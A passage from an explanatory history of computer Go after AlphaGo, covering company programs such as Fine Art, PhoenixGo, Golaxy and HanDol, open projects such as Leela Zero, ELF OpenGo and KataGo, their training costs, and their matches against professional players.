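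The computers used during games explain less of Zen's advantage over other independent programs. At the *Hundred and thirty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017), held that July, Zen ran on a server with one GTX 1080 graphics card and Leela on a desktop processor with the faster GTX 1080 Ti. Zen won all three of their games. It also won both games against Aya, which had an older card. Five games is a small sample, but the results suggest that Zen's advantage came from its training and code. Dwango's help with training may have helped Zen more than the server did.

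Training is also where DeepMind's resources mattered most. In September 2016 Zen's versions 12.4 and 12.5 were almost equal in strength, and pookpooi wondered in *Zen19K 8d* whether DeepMind had improved AlphaGo after the paper with some "secret sauce". DeepMind's account of October 2017 suggests he was right, since the value network that helped beat Lee Sedol had learned from games played with search. Such games take much more computation than games between policy networks. A small team that followed the 2016 paper would not have known to use them, and might not have had the computing power to generate them.

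Team size probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of money. Tencent had 13 researchers on Fine Art, according to the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, while Zen had two main developers and some help from its partners. Tencent could also pay for computers. In March 2017 Kato reported that Zen, now running on a server with four newer Titan X cards, had been "easily beaten by Fine Art".

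The older developers' experience helped them less than one might expect. Yuandong Tian, who wrote Facebook's DarkForest, pointed out in March 2016 that DeepMind had experienced developers too, some of whom had worked on Go programs for ten years. Much of what the older developers knew also concerned patterns and simulations, which the networks were replacing. Coulom found his experience of little help when his 20-layer network misjudged very long chains of stones. Each layer passes information only one point further across the board, so the network can fail to connect the two ends of a long chain. He tried several ways to pass the information along faster, but they all made the network much slower. "Adding more layers is simple and works," he concluded. More layers also need more computing power, which independent developers were short of.

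Fine Art beat Zen in March 2017, seven months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, so the move to zero-style training can't explain why Zen lost its lead. It may well explain why the older programs did not recover. Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes three jumps in the strength of Go programs, from tree search, neural networks and better reinforcement learning. Zen and Crazy Stone adopted neural networks within months, training them on free records of human games. The third jump requires a program to generate millions of its own games. Pascutto started again with Leela Zero, which used volunteers' computers to generate them, while Dwango closed its Zen project six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

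## New company programs in China, Japan and Korea

Tencent had no Go program when DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper appeared, and fourteen months later its program Fine Art was beating Zen. By 2019 a second team at Tencent, a Beijing start-up, a Korean games company and a group of Japanese firms had also built strong programs. Most of the public information about these programs comes from interviews and press statements. The companies had reason to stress their own inventions and published few figures that others could check.

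### Fine Art

Tencent's program Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese) began with an internal message on 28 January 2016, within a day of the AlphaGo paper's publication. Vice president Yao Xing asked the engineer Liu Yongsheng whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested starting with chess if he didn't. Liu knew little about the subject and read up on it over the Chinese New Year holidays, according to Synced (2017), an AI news site that interviewed him after Fine Art's first tournament.

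By 4 March Liu had a demo that played at about 5 kyu. Tencent formally started the project at the end of that month. By the end of June the program had passed amateur 6 dan, a gain of roughly ten handicap stones over the demo in under four months. It first beat a professional on 23 August, and by the end of November it had won online games against Ke Jie and other world champions.

Liu's demo was running five days before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began in March 2016, so the work was a response to January's news of AlphaGo's published method and its win over Fan Hui. Quartz dates the start of the work to March, but that is when Tencent assembled its team.

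Fine Art had the main parts of AlphaGo and, like it, learned first from human game records and then from self-play. Liu told Synced that the design "more or less follows" the 2016 paper, but he said his team had improved on it by finding ways to generate better self-play games, which made the value network more accurate. He also claimed that Fine Art was much better than many other programs at capturing races, fights in which two groups surround each other and the first to run out of empty neighbouring points is captured.

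The first improvement may resemble DeepMind's then-unpublished step of training the value network on games played with search, but Liu did not describe his method. Tencent promised to publish the details and data in academic papers, but these do not seem to have appeared, so outsiders could not tell how much of Fine Art's strength came from new methods.

Tencent also emphasized the professionals who played against Fine Art. By 9 March 2017 the program had played more than 500 games on Fox Go, Tencent's own Go server, and the team had hired Luo Xihe, 9p, as a training partner. China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) lists games against people among the reasons for the program's success. These games can hardly have mattered as training data, since 500 is very few for training a value network. Liu more convincingly explains that once ordinary players could no longer beat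 the program, the team needed top players to measure its strength and find its mistakes. Owning Fox Go gave Tencent a steady supply of them.

Liu gave no hardware figures, but he said that the version running on several machines used fewer resources than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo, and that Fine Art therefore did not owe its tournament win to computing power. Fine Art could still have used a lot of hardware, because the largest AlphaGo in DeepMind's paper ran on a very big cluster. The comparison also seems to cover only the computers used during games. The team generated training data on Tencent's cloud, and Liu did not say how much computing that took.

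Fine Art probably moved to zero-style training after the AlphaGo Zero paper, as other leading programs did, but Tencent does not seem to have documented when or how.

Tencent had business reasons for the project besides publicity. Liu expected it to benefit players on Fox Go first and Tencent's computer games later. Expert players had long complained that the games were too easy, and the company hoped to make its computer-controlled opponents stronger, according to China Daily's *Local tech majors mine data to develop top online games* (2017). Synced (2019) described Fine Art as the predecessor of Wukong, Tencent's program for the mobile game Honor of Kings, though this does not show that Wukong reused any of Fine Art's methods.

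On 23 April 2018, Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national Go team. The Chinese Go Association extended the arrangement by three years in 2020, as Wang reported for Xinhua in *中国围棋队与人工智能“绝艺”再续新缘*. In the same report, the world champion Jiang Weijie said the players used Fine Art mainly to study openings.

This put players in other countries at a disadvantage. The Japanese professional Hirofumi Ohashi, in his column *人間×AI 人を超えた先にあるもの* (2019), wrote that only top Chinese players could use Fine Art, and that it won at least 90% of its games against the best free programs. Chinese players could therefore find answers to the openings that Japanese and Korean players had prepared with those weaker programs. Ohashi advised a rival project, so he had no motive to flatter Fine Art, but he did have a motive to make a Japanese program seem urgently needed. He also did not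 say what hardware Fine Art ran on or how many games the win rate was based on.

In March 2026 Tencent told staff that it was disbanding the AI Lab and moving some of the lab's employees to the team behind Hunyuan, its large language model, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). The effect on Fine Art is unclear.

### PhoenixGo

Tencent's second program, PhoenixGo, came from a different part of the company than Fine Art. A few engineers who worked on machine translation for the messaging app WeChat built it alongside their normal work. In the forum thread *Another Go AI Opensourced*, begun by Bonobo (2018), a member named Uberdude wrote that separate teams had developed the two programs, he believed independently.

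WeChat's engineers followed the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017. WeChat had just built a platform that used idle servers for machine learning, and PhoenixGo ran self-play on thousands of them, according to WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. The servers' ordinary processors evaluate neural networks much more slowly than GPUs or DeepMind's TPUs, but the team could compensate by using many of them. Most university groups lacked the hardware to repeat DeepMind's work, while Tencent already had some of it because it had paid for servers to run WeChat.

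At the end of January 2018, just over three months after the paper appeared, PhoenixGo began playing on Fox Go under the name "BensonDarr". By the end of April it had won more than 200 games in a row there and finished first in a tournament that Fine Art also entered.

Fine Art and PhoenixGo came from the same company, so they allow a rough comparison of DeepMind's two methods. Fine Art's team of 13 took about a year after the 2016 paper to build a program that won about 90% of its games against champions. PhoenixGo's official citation names six people, who had a program of at least comparable strength six months after the 2017 paper. They described themselves as technical people without expertise in Go and thanked DeepMind for making the project possible. This is consistent with the 2017 method being much easier to follow, but the later team also had better tools, and one tournament win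 does not establish that PhoenixGo was stronger than Fine Art.

Tencent released PhoenixGo on 11 May 2018, after the engineers had spent a week cleaning up the code. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *PhoenixGo*, made two things available:

- the source code of the program that plays games, including its tree search
- the weights of a trained network with 20 blocks, the smaller of the two sizes in the AlphaGo Zero paper

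They did not release the training code because it was too closely tied to Tencent's internal platform. Anyone with a suitable computer could use PhoenixGo, but nobody could continue its training without writing the missing code. At first, home users had to compile the program on Linux, and on a Mac it could not use the graphics card. Li and Lu reported in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* that a Windows version was still in preparation. Windows packages came later.

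Li and Lu also relayed the team's claim that several innovations had made its training more efficient. Outsiders couldn't check this without the training code or the number of games and servers used, but they had the network, so they could check claims about playing strength. The team promised strong professional play on a single GPU and superhuman play on several GPUs or machines. To demonstrate the program's strength on a single GPU, the team ran a test account on Fox Go using one Tesla P40, a server card about as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti in a good gaming computer, and reported a very high win rate against people. The release also contains example settings for 32 and 256 GPUs. If the team used anything like that many in tournaments, its results there are weak evidence of how well the program plays on a home computer.

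The engineers said they wanted to help researchers, hobbyists and players who study computer moves. They offered nothing for sale, so Tencent presumably gained publicity and a test of its server platform. Development soon stopped, and the last change in the official code repository, Tencent's *PhoenixGo* (2018), dates from 11 March 2019, ten months after the release. The weights stayed in use after that because other developers built their own programs on them.

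### Golaxy

Golaxy came from a much smaller company. Its developer, Jin Xing, had studied at Tsinghua University and worked for IBM, Alibaba and Tencent. He left Tencent in 2017 and founded Beijing Thinker Technology in January 2018, he said in a May 2019 interview that the forum member 0714952377 translated in *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*. The company took over Shensuanzi ("Abacus"), a Go program from Tsinghua, and launched it as Golaxy on 12 April 2018. The company had a superhuman program within about three months of its founding because it built on the university's work, but Jin did not say when that work began. The investment firm NCF Group provided the money, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI*.

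Golaxy's network adds two outputs to the two in AlphaGo Zero's. The score output predicts the final margin in points, and the area output presumably predicts which points of the board each player will control. These additions address a well-known habit of earlier programs, which gave points away when ahead and played hopeless tricks when behind because they played only to win, whether by half a point or 50. Golaxy keeps playing to increase its lead or reduce its deficit, which Jin called "non-compromising Go".

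Predicting the score also helps with komi, which caused Zen's trouble in March 2017. Jin gave the example of a March 2019 game in Japan, where Golaxy, playing Black, finished seven points ahead before komi and estimated its chance of winning at 99%. A program that assumed a komi of 7.5 would have counted the same position as a half-point loss. According to *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, a 2018 company text, the developers adapted the program to other komi values and board sizes through transfer learning, which means training an existing network further under new conditions instead of starting again.

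Users could see Golaxy's score estimates. The company gave European professionals free use of the program for a year from October 2018, and Kachanovskyi (2018) used it to review a title game in *European Championship 2018 final game (Pavol vs Ilya)*. The review included estimates of how many points individual mistakes lost, for example 6.5 points for Black's move 45. A loss in points is easier for a human to learn from than a drop in winning chances.

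Golaxy's extra outputs were a real addition to DeepMind's design, but it was not a different kind of program. You Xiaochuan, who introduced Golaxy to the European professionals, wrote that it adopted AlphaGo's basic architecture. In *interview with the author of the Go program Golaxy* (2023), Jin said that he had read DeepMind's two papers repeatedly and that every superhuman Go program draws on them. These later descriptions from the company contradict a claim, reported by Wang (2018) in *Ke Jie to battle Chinese AI Go program*, that Golaxy's algorithm was very different from AlphaGo's. At the launch, Jin told reporters that Golaxy had learned from DeepMind's paper but made "breakthroughs" that exceeded AlphaGo, as Gao reported in *Chinese AI Go program wins faceoff with top player Ke Jie*. That claim is harder to assess.

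Jin also said that Golaxy could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games. In May 2019 he said that a few dozen GPUs produced 10,000 to 20,000 self-play games a day and that each game took one to two hours. The computers would have had to play about 400 to 1,700 games at once, which is possible because one GPU can serve many games at the same time. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 1.6 million games a day, at least 80 times as many.

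If Golaxy had kept up that pace since its launch, it would have played about four to eight million games by the time of the interview. That ranges from about as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days to about 60% more. It is far fewer than the 29 million games of the 40-day run, so the claim to have used fewer games is believable when compared with that run. Whether Golaxy reached the same level can't be tested, because AlphaGo never played it and Thinker did not release its program or weights. Jin also didn't say whether Golaxy's training began with human games, which he thought should give a higher starting point.

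His approach has some indirect support. In the KataGo paper of February 2019, David Wu reported that a network learned faster when it was also trained to predict the score and the owner of each point. One likely reason is that the network can then learn from the owners of all 361 points in a finished game, instead of only the result. Wu published his experiments and code, so other developers could test this, but Thinker published nothing comparable.

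Jin said in 2019 that prize money had been the company's only income. Golaxy won 650,000 yuan in two tournaments in the summer of 2018, enough to buy 13 to 21 V100 graphics cards at the 30,000 to 50,000 yuan each that Jin quoted. The program trained on more cards than that. Thinker then built an app for ordinary players, who could play against Golaxy at different levels. By 2023, Jin was describing a wider range of products, including game reviews, puzzles and live analysis of tournaments. Golaxy's code remained closed. Jin argued that opening it would not make the program stronger, because success in computer Go depends on a few core developers.

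### HanDol and GLOBIS-AQZ

The Korean games company NHN released HanDol 1.0 in December 2017 after ten months of development, according to Jin-gyu Lee's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'*. This version probably followed the 2016 AlphaGo method, since the AlphaGo Zero paper had come out only two months earlier. NHN's statement to the Korean news site MyDaily supports this. The company said HanDol had learned from games people had played on its Go site, Hangame Baduk, since 1999, according to Yeo (여). It is unclear whether later versions also used these games.

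NHN reported that versions 2.0 and 3.0 of HanDol each beat the previous version in over 90% of games. Together, these results would imply a gain of more than 760 Elo points, but the games were again between versions of one program, and NHN did not include the number of games or the hardware with its claim. It also did not publish the size of its team or training cluster. HanDol's results against outside opponents are better evidence. It beat five leading Korean professionals around the end of 2018 and came third behind Fine Art and Golaxy at a tournament in August 2019.

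Jin-gyu Lee attributed HanDol's gap with Fine Art to China's larger investment and greater number of specialists. The article supports this with a survey of national AI talent, not with figures about the two teams. Golaxy also finished ahead of HanDol despite training on only a few dozen GPUs, so money is at best part of the explanation.

NHN used HanDol both as a feature of its Go site, where anyone could play against it, and as advertising. In December 2019 the company helped organise Lee Sedol's retirement match and supplied HanDol as his opponent. It said it hoped to attract more people to Go and to support the Korean AI industry.

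The Japanese project GLOBIS-AQZ, announced on 18 April 2019, started later and had access to more computing power. It built on AQ, a program by Yu Yamaguchi. GLOBIS, a business education company, and the software firm Triple-ize paid for the work. AIST, a national research institute, provided time on its supercomputer ABCI, and the Nihon Ki-in cooperated. Ohashi, the project's technical adviser, wrote that it aimed to build the world's best Go program and use it to train young Japanese professionals.

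ABCI, one of the fastest computers in the world, had 4,352 GPUs, more than twice as many as Facebook had used for self-play. Other researchers shared the machine, however, and Ohashi did not say how much of it the Go project received. Triple-ize had earlier developed its program Raynz from the open-source program Ray without such computing power. In June 2018 a spokesperson complained to TechWave (2018) that teams with money for servers were beating teams with better algorithms. Ten months later the company was helping to fund the Go project that used ABCI.

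GLOBIS-AQZ was at first a private tool for Japanese professionals, but GLOBIS later released it free for Windows and Linux, with source code under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute the program. It supports Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5 and Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Users can play against it or have it analyse their games, but the release, like PhoenixGo's, leaves out the training code. Outsiders can measure the program's strength, but not how much of ABCI's computing power was used to train it.

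## How open projects reached superhuman strength

Tencent and GLOBIS let people download PhoenixGo and GLOBIS-AQZ but kept the training code private. The developers of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo released their training code, along with many games and networks from training. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a superhuman program needed and how quickly that amount fell.

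### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto worked out the cost of repeating AlphaGo Zero's training on 20 October 2017, the day after the paper appeared. As Pascutto (2017) explained in *Zero performance*, a mailing-list thread, he had rebuilt DeepMind's 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast gaming card. The 1,600 playouts for one move took 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds at DeepMind. Assuming 200 moves per game, DeepMind's 29 million games would occupy his card for

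29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He was interested in asking volunteers to help train the network, because a home computer would be fast enough to play well with the finished version. But he expected only about 10 volunteers, who would need 170 years to train it. Even with a lot of luck, he expected 80, who would need 20 years.

Other programmers on the list advised Pascutto to start with a smaller network. Halving the number of blocks and filters would cut the computation to about an eighth, and he thought 400 playouts per move might be enough instead of 1,600. Together these changes would reduce the estimated time from 1,700 years to 53, or about five years with ten volunteers. He expected a small network to need fewer games too, and the project could keep those games to train a larger network later. Pascutto also calculated that one card could train a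 new version in about 4.5 hours but would need 8.5 days to play 400 test games with it. Nearly all the work was therefore playing games, which volunteers could share.

Pascutto released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017. He had adapted it from his older program, according to notes in Leela's code repository. The introduction to Leela Zero's code says it is, for all intents and purposes, "an open source AlphaGo Zero", but that users still need the network weights. Pascutto made one small correction to DeepMind's network by adding an 18th input grid, because the original 17 made the edge of the board slightly easier for Black to detect than for White.

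Volunteers began playing training games on 10 November, using a network of one block and eight filters. Each volunteer needed a reasonably modern graphics card and installed a small program that connected to Pascutto's server, played games in the background and uploaded each one when it ended. According to Leela Zero's list of frequently asked questions, these games used 3,200 playouts per move, with random noise added for variety. The noise sometimes produced absurd games. For example, if Black passed on the first move, White could pass too and win immediately because of komi.

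The project tested each new network against the best one so far. It used a sequential test, which checks the score during the match and stops once the result is clear. A new network replaced the best one if the test showed with 95% confidence that it would win at least 55% of games, a lead of 35 Elo points. Weak networks could fail after a few dozen games, whereas DeepMind had always played 400.

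This procedure found stronger networks but exaggerated their progress, as a player pointed out in the forum thread *LZ's progression*. In a 400-game match, a network as strong as the current one has about a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 55%. If the project tests dozens of candidates, a few will pass by luck, and each adds at least 35 points to the published curve. By the time Leela Zero had 20 blocks, its rating was approaching 12,000, according to *Leela Zero progress thread*. That rating can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, which is on a different scale.

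Far more people joined than Pascutto had expected. SHINE's spring 2018 report *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* puts the number of volunteers at about 500 a day, with never fewer than 200 at once. Pascutto told the reporters that the project was still probably several hundred times slower than AlphaZero, which used 5,000 chips. He equated each chip with four high-end graphics cards. By that estimate, the volunteers' computers together matched roughly 40 to 100 such cards. That is fewer cards than volunteers, presumably because many volunteers had older cards or ran the program only part of the day.

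After four months Leela Zero was beating strong professionals, although it still made some amateurish mistakes. Its developer said he was sure it had surpassed humans in an interview the European Go Federation published on 24 May 2018 (*Gian-Carlo Pascutto*). He was judging his own program, but the claim is plausible. KataGo's developer later put the start of superhuman play at about Leela Zero's network number 130, and the project eventually passed number 270.

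Leela Zero's network had 15 blocks in late April 2018 and later grew to 20, which at first did not make it stronger. Contributors then trained a 40-block network partly on games from Facebook's program. This network was much stronger but took twice as long to evaluate a position, so the project did not switch to it immediately.

Progress had stalled by the time Pascutto announced that he would close the training server. According to the forum member Sigaty, who relayed the announcement, he planned to keep it running until 31 January 2021, or longer if a final reduction in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) restarted progress. He suggested that volunteers join SAI, a related program, or KataGo. The server closed on 15 February 2021, after more than three years. The last network had 40 blocks with 256 filters, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's larger network.

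Leela Zero also inspired a chess program, Leela Chess Zero, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a paper on attempts to rebuild AlphaZero. The paper also claims that efforts to replicate the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere". This is a fair description of the open projects but not of companies such as Tencent, which had built Fine Art from the 2016 method.

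### ELF OpenGo, Minigo and AQ

Facebook's researchers started ELF OpenGo in January 2018 and had a superhuman program by April. The program reused the handling of the rules from DarkForest, Facebook's earlier Go program, and ran on ELF, a platform for training programs on games. According to Tian's slides, the first version of the system used 300 to 2,000 GPUs for self-play and another 100 for testing new networks.

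This first network, which the team calls the prototype, beat leading Korean professionals. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of its weights and the code on 2 May 2018, six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. However, nobody could have repeated the training exactly, because the team had mixed the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero methods and changed the code while the network was still learning.

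Tian and colleagues therefore trained a second network from random weights with fixed code. They used 2,000 V100 GPUs for self-play and eight more to adjust the weights. In about 16 days the system played 20 million games and completed 1.5 million training steps. The team says it was superhuman after nine days.

No professional tested the second network, so that figure depends on comparisons with the prototype. The second network matched the prototype after roughly a million training steps. If training ran at a steady pace, this was on day 10 or 11, so the team presumably counted the network as superhuman slightly before it matched the prototype. Its strength also fluctuated throughout training, even against weak opponents, which makes any exact day doubtful.

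Much of the engineering went into keeping the GPUs busy. A GPU evaluates positions far more efficiently in batches than one at a time, so each GPU ran 32 self-play programs and evaluated up to 128 positions at once. This produced more games overall but made each one slow. A game took about an hour, while a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes. Under AlphaGo Zero's method, the machines had to discard unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. AlphaZero's method avoided much of this waste, which helps explain why it suited Facebook's hardware.

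Facebook AI Research (2019) published the new network in February 2019, along with the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks. It acknowledged that most researchers still lacked the computing power to repeat the training, but they could at least use the games to study the later stages of training without running self-play themselves.

Two other open programs, Minigo and AQ, date from the same period. Minigo came from the team behind TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, so Google released an open program of this kind although DeepMind did not. GLOBIS-AQZ was later built on AQ. Tian and colleagues briefly rank Minigo and AQ as about equal to Leela Zero, but give no match results.

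### KataGo

David Wu developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street, which supported the early training runs. It is a zero-style program, but Wu gave it some hand-coded knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero did not use, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones.

KataGo's training history describes three runs before volunteers took over. The first lasted seven days in February 2019, used up to 35 V100 GPUs and ended at a level Wu calls "just barely superhuman". The second ran for 19 days in May and June 2019 on up to 28 GPUs and overtook the first after three and a half days. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes the improvement to major bug fixes and minor optimisations. By the end, the second run was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo. It had reached barely superhuman play in at most about 100 GPU-days. Facebook trained for nine days on 2,000 GPUs, or 18,000 GPU-days,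 though its network was probably stronger than KataGo's was after three and a half days.

The third run took about five months between December 2019 and June 2020, mostly on 46 GPUs. It passed the second run's final strength within two weeks. Its last 20-block network was 737 Elo points stronger than the 20-block network from June 2019, so the improvement did not come only from making networks bigger. A 40-block network from the same run was stronger still. Wu used no outside data for the first 117 days, then experimented with it.

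On 28 November 2020, less than three months before Leela Zero's server closed, KataGo opened its training to volunteers. By July 2026, KataGo's training site listed 1,413 contributors, 95.3 million training games and 944 networks. The five most active accounts had supplied 36% of the games, so the project depended heavily on a few people with a lot of hardware. In the latest week, 30 contributors had produced about 133,000 training games, as many as Facebook's system had produced in under three hours.

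KataGo's strongest networks no longer come only from its main training run. In March and April 2026 the project added two networks from a contributor called hzy, who was supported by the company ZhiziGo. For the first, hzy trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The second was the project's highest-rated network in July. Because KataGo had published its games, someone outside the core team could improve on the official networks.

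### What the training cost

One GPU running for a year does one GPU-year of work, and a TPU-year is the same for Google's chips. Wu gives these totals in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*:

| Training run | Chips | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, second network | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
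| KataGo, June 2019 | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

Wu counts 13 to 14 days of training for Facebook's ELF instead of 16 because the team chose its final version from shortly before the end of the run. The total for ELF is 2,000 GPUs × 13.5 days / 365, or 74 GPU-years, and for KataGo it is 27 GPUs × 19 days / 365, or 1.4 GPU-years. The ratio is about 53, which Wu rounds to 50. The comparison is fair because both programs used the same kind of GPU and reached about the same strength. Wu also counted the network evaluations in self-play, adjusted for network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

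The figure for AlphaZero is harder to use because it depends heavily on which point in training one chooses. It corresponds to about three days on 5,000 TPUs. The 34 hours in DeepMind's preprint would come to only 19 TPU-years, and the 13 days that VentureBeat reported for the later version to 178. AlphaZero needed eight hours, or less than five TPU-years, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

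TPU-years also can't be converted reliably into GPU-years, because the chips' relative speed depends on the task and the software. Tian and colleagues cite an image-recognition benchmark in which one TPU was about as fast as eight V100s. But in Go, each of their V100s generated moves at roughly half the speed of one of AlphaGo Zero's self-play machines. If each of those machines contained one TPU, a TPU was about as fast as two V100s. If each contained four, like the machine AlphaGo Zero used in matches, a TPU was only about half as fast as a V100. AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years could therefore equal anything from about 20 to 330 GPU-years, so it is unclear whether Facebook or DeepMind used more computing power.

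To measure how much computation each technique saved KataGo, Wu removed them one at a time in two-day training runs. Predicting the final score and the owner of each point saved the most, a factor of 1.65, followed by global pooling (1.60), which gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board. The hand-made Go features, with small optimisations for ending games, saved a factor of 1.55. Searching deeply on only a quarter of moves saved 1.37, because games finish sooner and give the network more results to learn from. Predicting the opponent's reply saved 1.30. Making the search try some unlikely moves, but removing most of those trials from the training targets so the network doesn't learn to play bad moves, saved 1.25. The factors multiply to about 9.1, well short of the total saving of 50. Wu thinks the short runs understate the gains and attributes some of the rest to differences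 in software. KataGo also began with a six-block network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as its final network, while Facebook trained a 20-block network from the start.

Leela Zero has no total in GPU-years because its volunteers used many different cards. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* instead compares network evaluations and finds KataGo at least ten times as efficient. Wu warns that this estimate is very rough. Some of Leela Zero's data was missing, bugs had slowed the first 10 to 15% of its training, and he did not count the computation used to produce the games Leela Zero took from Facebook's program. Every total in the table also leaves out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, including Facebook's prototype and KataGo's run of February 2019. A new developer would have had to run some of these too.

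### Two routes to the same strength

Facebook followed DeepMind's published method closely and relied on hardware to make up for the method's inefficiency. Few other developers could have done the same. At the 30,000 to 50,000 yuan per V100 that Golaxy's developer quoted, 2,000 cards would have cost 60 to 100 million yuan. A small company could have afforded the 28 cards in KataGo's second run, at 0.8 to 1.4 million yuan, but Wu's better methods came about ten months after Facebook's prototype.

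Leela Zero's volunteers had neither Facebook's hardware nor Wu's methods, but if Pascutto was right in May 2018, they did not take much longer than Facebook to reach superhuman play. The late-April version of Leela Zero was still much weaker than ELF's prototype and lost nearly all its games against it, although both programs may already have been better than any human. Pooling computers therefore seems to have been enough to reach superhuman strength fairly soon, while matching the best open program took longer and was done with help from Facebook's data.

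The slower projects also benefited from the faster ones and from each other. Pascutto told the European Go Federation that Facebook's results gave him a good idea of where his project would end up. Wu borrowed the prediction of the opponent's reply from DarkForest, the method of growing a network in steps from Leela Zero, and a search setting from SAI. He could also measure his progress against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because both had published their networks. One person working in 2017 with only DeepMind's paper therefore could not have achieved KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation.

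By the time Wu revised his paper in November 2020, several people had used KataGo's code to train networks from random play on a single GPU. The networks reached strong or top amateur level within days.

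## Matches against professional players

Only games against people can show directly whether a program is superhuman, because games between programs show only which one is stronger. Professionals played most of the new programs between 2016 and 2019. Some of these were championship games with three hours a side and others were quick games on a server owned by the program's developer, so a score means little unless the conditions are known.

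### DeepZenGo in slow games

In November 2016 DeepZenGo lost a three-game match to Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, 2–1. The Nihon Ki-in set the games without a handicap, under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5 points. Each side had two hours, then three 60-second periods, and a player who moved within a period kept it. DeepZenGo ran on 44 processor cores and four Titan X graphics cards, according to the list of human–program matches at computer-go.info.

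Cho had been the world's leading player in the 1980s but was no longer the best in Japan. The European Go Federation judged Zen very close to top professional level in *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (2016), and thought a program that easily beat such players was probably still hard to make. Michael Redmond, 9p, said in American Go E-Journal's *Cho defeats Deep Zen Go; Game 2 Tonight at 11* (2016) that in the first game Zen "played a pro level opening and middle game, but lost in the endgame".

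Zen next faced stronger opponents at the World Go Championship of 21–23 March 2017. CWI's *World Go Championship 2017* records that, with three hours per player, Zen lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of Korea and beat Iyama Yuta of Japan. Its value network had learned the wrong komi, which may be why it lost the first game. In June it won one game and lost one at the Mlily Cup, another world championship.

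Dwango ended the project in March and April 2018 with three more even games at three hours a side. Zen lost to Mi, then beat Park and Cho. Against Mi, macelee wrote, Zen built up a huge lead, and other programs estimated Mi's chance of winning at only about 20%, but Zen again played the endgame badly. Zen won five of its eleven games across the four events. That is about what one would expect from a leading professional, so Zen never met the definition of superhuman play.

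### Fine Art, Golaxy and the value of a handicap

Fine Art and Zen, the winner and runner-up of a computer tournament in Tokyo a week earlier, each beat Ichiriki Ryo, 7p, on 26 March 2017. Both games were even, which was new for this yearly event. *Densei matches* gives time limits of 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move for the first game, apparently Zen's, and twice as much for the other. Power (2017) noted in *The Power Report* that Fine Art could have won by a large margin but chose a small endgame move that was enough to win.

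This was a good result for Fine Art but weak evidence that it was superhuman, because Zen had beaten the same opponent days after losing to Mi and Park. Ke Jie's online games against Fine Art are more informative. *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (Amtiskaw, 2017) collects 21 of them from Tencent's server Fox Go, all played by late March 2017. Ke won most of the early games and lost most of the later ones.

Fine Art then began giving handicaps. In *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d pla*, the forum member youngpro counted 68 wins and 22 losses on one account and 19 wins and 12 losses on another. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that after an upgrade on 10 January 2018, Fine Art played 34 games against professionals, giving two stones in each, and won 30. On 17 January it gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in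 77 moves. Ke conceded that Fine Art was as strong as he was even after giving two stones. The federation's report doesn't mention time limits or hardware.

Two-stone games are a stricter test once a program wins nearly all of its even games. A program that wins 95% of its games has a 60% chance of winning ten in a row, so a 10–0 score barely distinguishes it from one that wins 99.9%. A handicap lowers the win rate enough to show differences in strength. White loses about 7 points by giving up komi and about 14 more for each stone after the first, and so starts a two-stone game without komi about 20 points behind. Fine Art's 30 wins in 34 games correspond to a lead of about 350 Elo points on top of the handicap.

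A loss in a handicap game is harder to interpret, because a program can lose one and still be far stronger than any human in even games. When programs are trained on even games, their training includes few positions in which they are already far behind, and if the value network rates every move as losing, the search has little basis for preferring one move to another. Uberdude (2018) reported in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* that Li Qincheng, 9p, took two stones against Fine Art in November 2018 and won convincingly, but did not know whether White had kept its komi.

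Golaxy gave a smaller handicap, worth about half a stone. In the two weeks after its launch in April 2018, it played 30 games as White without komi and won 28, according to the company's *Golaxy Brief Introduction*. Park Junghwan was among the players it beat. Sixth Tone and Gao reported the score without mentioning that Golaxy played without komi, which made the result look less impressive than it was.

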